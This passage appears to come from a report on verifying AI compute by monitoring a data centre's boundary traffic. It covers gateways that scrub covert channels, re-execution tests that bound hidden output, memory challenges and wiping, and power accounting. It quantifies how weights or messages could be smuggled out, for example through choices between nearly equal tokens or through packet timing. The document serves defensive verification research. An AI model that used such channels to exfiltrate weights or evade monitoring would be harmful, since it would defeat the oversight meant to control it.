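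Hashing packet contents leaves other places to hide information. Every packet has a header with addresses and technical numbers, some of which the sender can choose freely. For example, a computer that opens a connection typically picks one of 28,232 port numbers, and that choice could carry almost 15 bits. The gateway overwrites such fields and keeps a table of the original values so that replies still reach the right program. Security researchers call a device that rewrites traffic this way an active warden.

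The replacement values must be random, and neither side may choose them. The operator's and the verifier's devices each generate a number and send the other a commitment to it. They then reveal the numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ. If the operator's number is 0110 and the verifier's is 1100, the result is 1010. As long as one of the two numbers is random, the result is random. Both sides watch the gateway's output to check that it uses the agreed values.

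The gateway also collects packets in a buffer and releases them on a fixed schedule. If it empties the buffer every 10 milliseconds, the number of packets in each batch could still carry about 19 bits on a 100 Gbit/s link, and their order could carry far more. Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose fixing the number and order of packets for each connection.

The operator also needs to stop the verifier from recovering text from the hashes. A hash of a single token is easy to decode, because the verifier can hash the model's entire vocabulary and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues assume that about 1,000 tokens could plausibly come next at each step, in which case a specialised chip could find any text of up to about seven tokens within a month. They recommend sending at least ten tokens together or computing each hash over about 100 packets. The second option is safer because real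 text can be much more predictable than they assume. If only ten tokens were plausible at each step, the same chip could find texts of about 20 tokens.

Older chips can do the hashing fast enough. A site with 100,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, would send out about 40 GB/s (320 Gbit/s) if every token travelled in its own 200-byte message. One hashing circuit on a Virtex-7, a 28 nm FPGA, handles 34 Gbit/s, so ten circuits could keep up with the whole site. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 12 such circuits would use about 13 per cent of a newer FPGA that costs around $4,000.

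So far, the gateway exists only as a specification and a Python simulation, which processed about 39 Mbit/s, less than 1/2,000 of the capacity of a 100 Gbit/s link. But its main parts have precedents. Germany's stock exchange uses 60 FPGA-based devices to record and timestamp its traffic, and researchers built an active warden from a programmable network switch. Cankaya notes that nobody has yet built an active warden as a fixed circuit on an FPGA. These precedents make the gateway's speed plausible, but they provide little evidence about whether it could withstand a determined state.

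### How much output can go unexplained

The record is useful only if the verifier can tell whether the declared computation produced the output. Suppose a model writes a 1,000-token answer and picks each token from a vocabulary of about 152,000. An operator who could replace the answer with any text of the same length would have about 17 bits of choice per token, or about 17,000 bits in total.

Suppose the verifier reruns the model with the same random seed. For 950 of the tokens, only one choice is consistent with the declared computation. For the other 50, two tokens have nearly equal scores, and rounding could explain either choice. The operator can hide one bit in each of these 50 choices, so the answer can carry 50 hidden bits instead of 17,000.

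*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of this kind, designed to stop thieves from hiding a model's weights in its answers. Anthropic already limits how much data can leave its systems to prevent weight theft, but Rinberg and colleagues point out that a limit can't easily cover the answers themselves, which can amount to about 1 TB a day. According to MATS, a research programme in which several of them took part, the test reduced the information that could escape to less than 0.5 per cent on a 30-billion-parameter model. Its false-alarm rate was 0.01 per cent.

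Cankaya and colleagues convert this result to about 0.1 hidden bits per token and apply it to a site with 200,000 GPUs. The first and third rows below use their estimates, and the second uses their figure of 19 bits per batch:

| Where information could hide | Limit | Time to send 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Choices between nearly equal tokens | 40 Mbit/s | 2.3 days |
| Number of packets per batch, on one link | 1.9 kbit/s | about 130 years |
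| Faked hardware failures | about 1 kbit per day | millions of years |

The first row is a worst case, in which every GPU is generating text at full speed and the operator controls all the answers. Even so, the choice of tokens is by far the largest remaining leak.

An operator could instead replace whole answers and hope that the audits miss them. If older chips re-execute one answer in 2,000, the verifier has a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of 6,000 replaced answers. At 17,000 bits each, those answers could carry about 13 MB. In the worst case, choices between nearly equal tokens could carry the same amount in under three seconds, and all would pass the audit. The verifier would therefore gain much more from reducing the tolerance for rounding than from auditing more answers.

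Exact re-execution would remove the tolerance. Cankaya's emulator is one way to do this, provided the operator records the right details of each run. Cankaya and colleagues also point to software DeepSeek published with its V4 model. The software gives identical results whatever the batch size, reportedly with little loss of speed. But some traffic can't be recomputed, such as temperature readings from a GPU, so the parties would have to agree how many of these readings may leave the site.

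*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 proposal, bases its design on this kind of limit. All traffic passes through a device called a verifier interlock, which records commitments to the encrypted data. The verifier then picks an output at random, and the operator must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. The better the prediction, the less information from undeclared work the output can carry.

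The proposal describes three ways to repeat the computation without revealing the operator's secrets. The first uses the operator's machine inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, to keep the machine from getting outside help. The second uses the verifier's machine inside an enclosure that the operator controls, to keep the data from leaking. The third uses a zero-knowledge proof. The proposal describes the architecture and possible attacks, but only outlines a plan for a prototype.

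Hashing encrypted data keeps readable text out of the interlock. But it also means that an operator who can freely choose the encryption keys could hide a message in them. Cankaya and colleagues suggest generating the keys jointly, in the same way as the random header values.

A low limit on hidden output makes it slow to move a model's weights, but it doesn't stop short messages. At 0.1 bits per token, a site could secretly send out text amounting to about 0.6 per cent of its declared output, even without compression. Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues more generally, in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, that a limit on leaked information doesn't necessarily limit the harm, because people who have coordinated in advance can use a tiny channel for the few facts that matter most. A single bit is enough to tell a military planner whether a simulated attack succeeded. The verifier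 therefore also needs evidence about what happens inside the boundary.

### Testing and wiping memory

A hidden computation has to keep its data somewhere. In a memory challenge, the verifier asks a machine for randomly chosen pieces of data that should be in its memory and measures how long it takes to answer. If the data is somewhere else, the answer should arrive late. Cankaya bases this on the following figures from manufacturers and earlier studies:

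| Source of the answer | Typical delay |
|---|---|
| Memory in the same server | 0.07–0.2 µs |
| Memory in another server | about 1–2 µs extra |
| A very fast solid-state drive | 3–6 µs |

The verifier can subtract any delay that stays constant, such as the time light spends in the cable. Random variation limits the test, but on a carefully tuned connection it ranges from tens to the low hundreds of nanoseconds, so an extra microsecond should be easy to detect. However, as far as Cankaya knows, nobody has distinguished the memory of two neighbouring servers over a network. Most earlier experiments placed the timing device much closer to the memory, in one case on a SIM card inside the device being tested.

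The same method can show that a machine has no spare memory. The verifier fills the memory with random noise that can't be compressed, then asks for random parts of it. If the operator is hiding 1 GB of data in a rack with 20.7 TB of fast memory, one part in 20,700 of the noise will be missing. The verifier needs about 62,000 challenges for a 95 per cent chance of requesting a missing part, which would take less than a fifth of a second at 3 µs each.

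Filling the memory takes much longer. A 100 Gbit/s link would need about 28 minutes to fill the rack's memory, in line with Cankaya's estimate of tens of minutes for the working memory of a whole group of accelerators. If the verifier did this once a day, the rack would lose about 2 per cent of its working time. Filling solid-state drives would take hours.

The engineering company Amodo Design has run the first wiping experiments intended for AI verification, which Cankaya describes as early work in progress. Wiping one rack reportedly took about 24 hours and left more than 100 TB unwiped. Keeping solid-state drives out of the monitored racks would probably help, because the drives are slow to fill and have spare capacity that the verifier can't easily reach.

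Wiping is most useful against hidden training, which has to preserve its progress from day to day. A model with a trillion weights commonly needs about 16 TB for this. Even at the worst-case leak of 40 Mbit/s, an operator would need 37 days to move that much data out of the site. If the verifier wiped the machines every day and allowed only declared data back in, the operator would lose most of the progress. Training methods that save only small updates would be harder to stop. The verifier would also have to wipe all the machines inside a boundary together or disconnect them from each other, because otherwise the operator could move the hidden data to a neighbouring machine.

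Between wipes, the verifier can compare the computing that the declared work required with what the hardware could have done. Power measurements might help. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) derives an upper limit on the hidden computing that could fit within a given power record, but leaves open how well such measurements work against an operator who is trying to deceive the verifier. At a 100 MW site, even a 3 per cent error in accounting for power use could leave 3 MW unexplained, enough to run 1,200 Rubin GPUs.

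An operator could also exaggerate how much computing its declared work needed. Baker and colleagues think this would be hardest to detect if the declared code included useless steps that the operator never ran. Re-execution would confirm the result, but it wouldn't show how much computing the operator used to get it.

### The bandwidth of training

This type of monitoring suits inference because a small group of accelerators can run a model by itself. Most heavy traffic stays inside the group, and the cable to the outside mainly carries requests, answers and occasional files. In training, however, thousands of accelerators constantly exchange updates. A single fast network card can carry 100 GB/s, more than twice the combined output of the 100,000-GPU inference site described above.

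According to Cankaya, the verifier can either draw the boundary around the whole training cluster or tap the fast internal links and record only random samples of their traffic. Amodo Design is studying whether optical splitters would work on links that send 53 to 112 billion symbols per second. A splitter diverts some of the link's light, and very fast links can tolerate little loss.

If the boundary surrounds the whole cluster, the tap captures training data going in and, much later, a finished model coming out. To check that model without repeating the entire training run, the verifier also needs commitments to intermediate states.

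Training also leaves more room for hidden data than inference does if the verifier tolerates rounding differences. If one bit of each weight could vary without raising suspicion, one copy of a trillion-weight model could hide 125 GB. Exact re-execution is therefore even more important for training, but neither the emulator nor RepOps can yet provide it for large training runs. For now, monitoring the boundary is much more convincing as a check on inference than on training.

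### Leaks to the verifier and false alarms

The audit room is the most sensitive part of the system for the operator, because the verifier's computers there handle model weights and customers' data, and a leak of only a few bits could matter. Cankaya would connect these computers only to the monitored links. The room might need only three racks of equipment, which would make it much easier to guard than the rest of the data centre.

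Even a perfectly sealed room has to release verdicts, and the verifier could use them to leak information. Its computers could block a message by deliberately disagreeing with the others, which would tell the verifier one bit. The timing of such a fault could reveal more, about 8.5 bits if the computers could choose any day of the year. Cankaya proposes releasing messages on a schedule that the verifier can't influence, and agreeing on a maximum number of faults before an investigation starts. Judging by Schroeder de Witt's argument, how many bits an operator could safely lose this way depends on what those bits reveal.

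The stored traffic is also a tempting target for thieves because it contains everything users wrote and received. It stays at the operator's site, but it includes some data that many services would otherwise delete. Baker and colleagues accept that storage raises confidentiality concerns and say there are several ways to reduce them. Shorter storage periods would be one, but they would also limit how far back the verifier could search.

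Some mismatches will come from faults rather than cheating. Even with a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, a verifier that makes 10,000 checks a day will get about one false alarm a day, so the parties need a way to tell faults from cheating.

Cankaya wants the parties to test the system together first, so they know how often each kind of error normally occurs. They would also agree in advance on steps that reveal more and more information until they can tell what caused a mismatch. A first step might be to repeat the check on different equipment, which should expose a random error. He hasn't worked out the later steps, and they may be difficult to negotiate, because an operator that did nothing wrong might have to reveal secrets to prove it.

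### What the equipment would cost

Cankaya thinks the monitoring equipment should cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. The gateway looks affordable, since Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with comparatively little spent on parts.

Storage is a larger expense. The 100,000-GPU site would send out about 1,260 petabytes (PB) a year, and hard drives for that much data would cost about €22.5 million. This is less than 1 per cent of the site's cost, although it covers only one copy and leaves out the servers that hold the drives. The operator could cut the data to about 25 PB by storing only the tokens, at four bytes each, and reconstructing the messages around them. The hashes would add another 200 PB if the tap hashed every packet separately,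 but only 2 PB if it hashed 100 packets at a time.

The costs of guards, enclosures and audit rooms are much less certain, because nobody has built a complete system. It is also unclear how much other traffic enters and leaves an AI data centre. Cankaya's cost estimate for the taps assumes that total traffic is at most about 100 times the traffic from users' requests and answers. At the 100,000-GPU site, that maximum would be 4 TB/s. The taps would then need about 1,000 hashing circuits instead of ten, and any traffic that the operator couldn't reproduce later would have to be stored.
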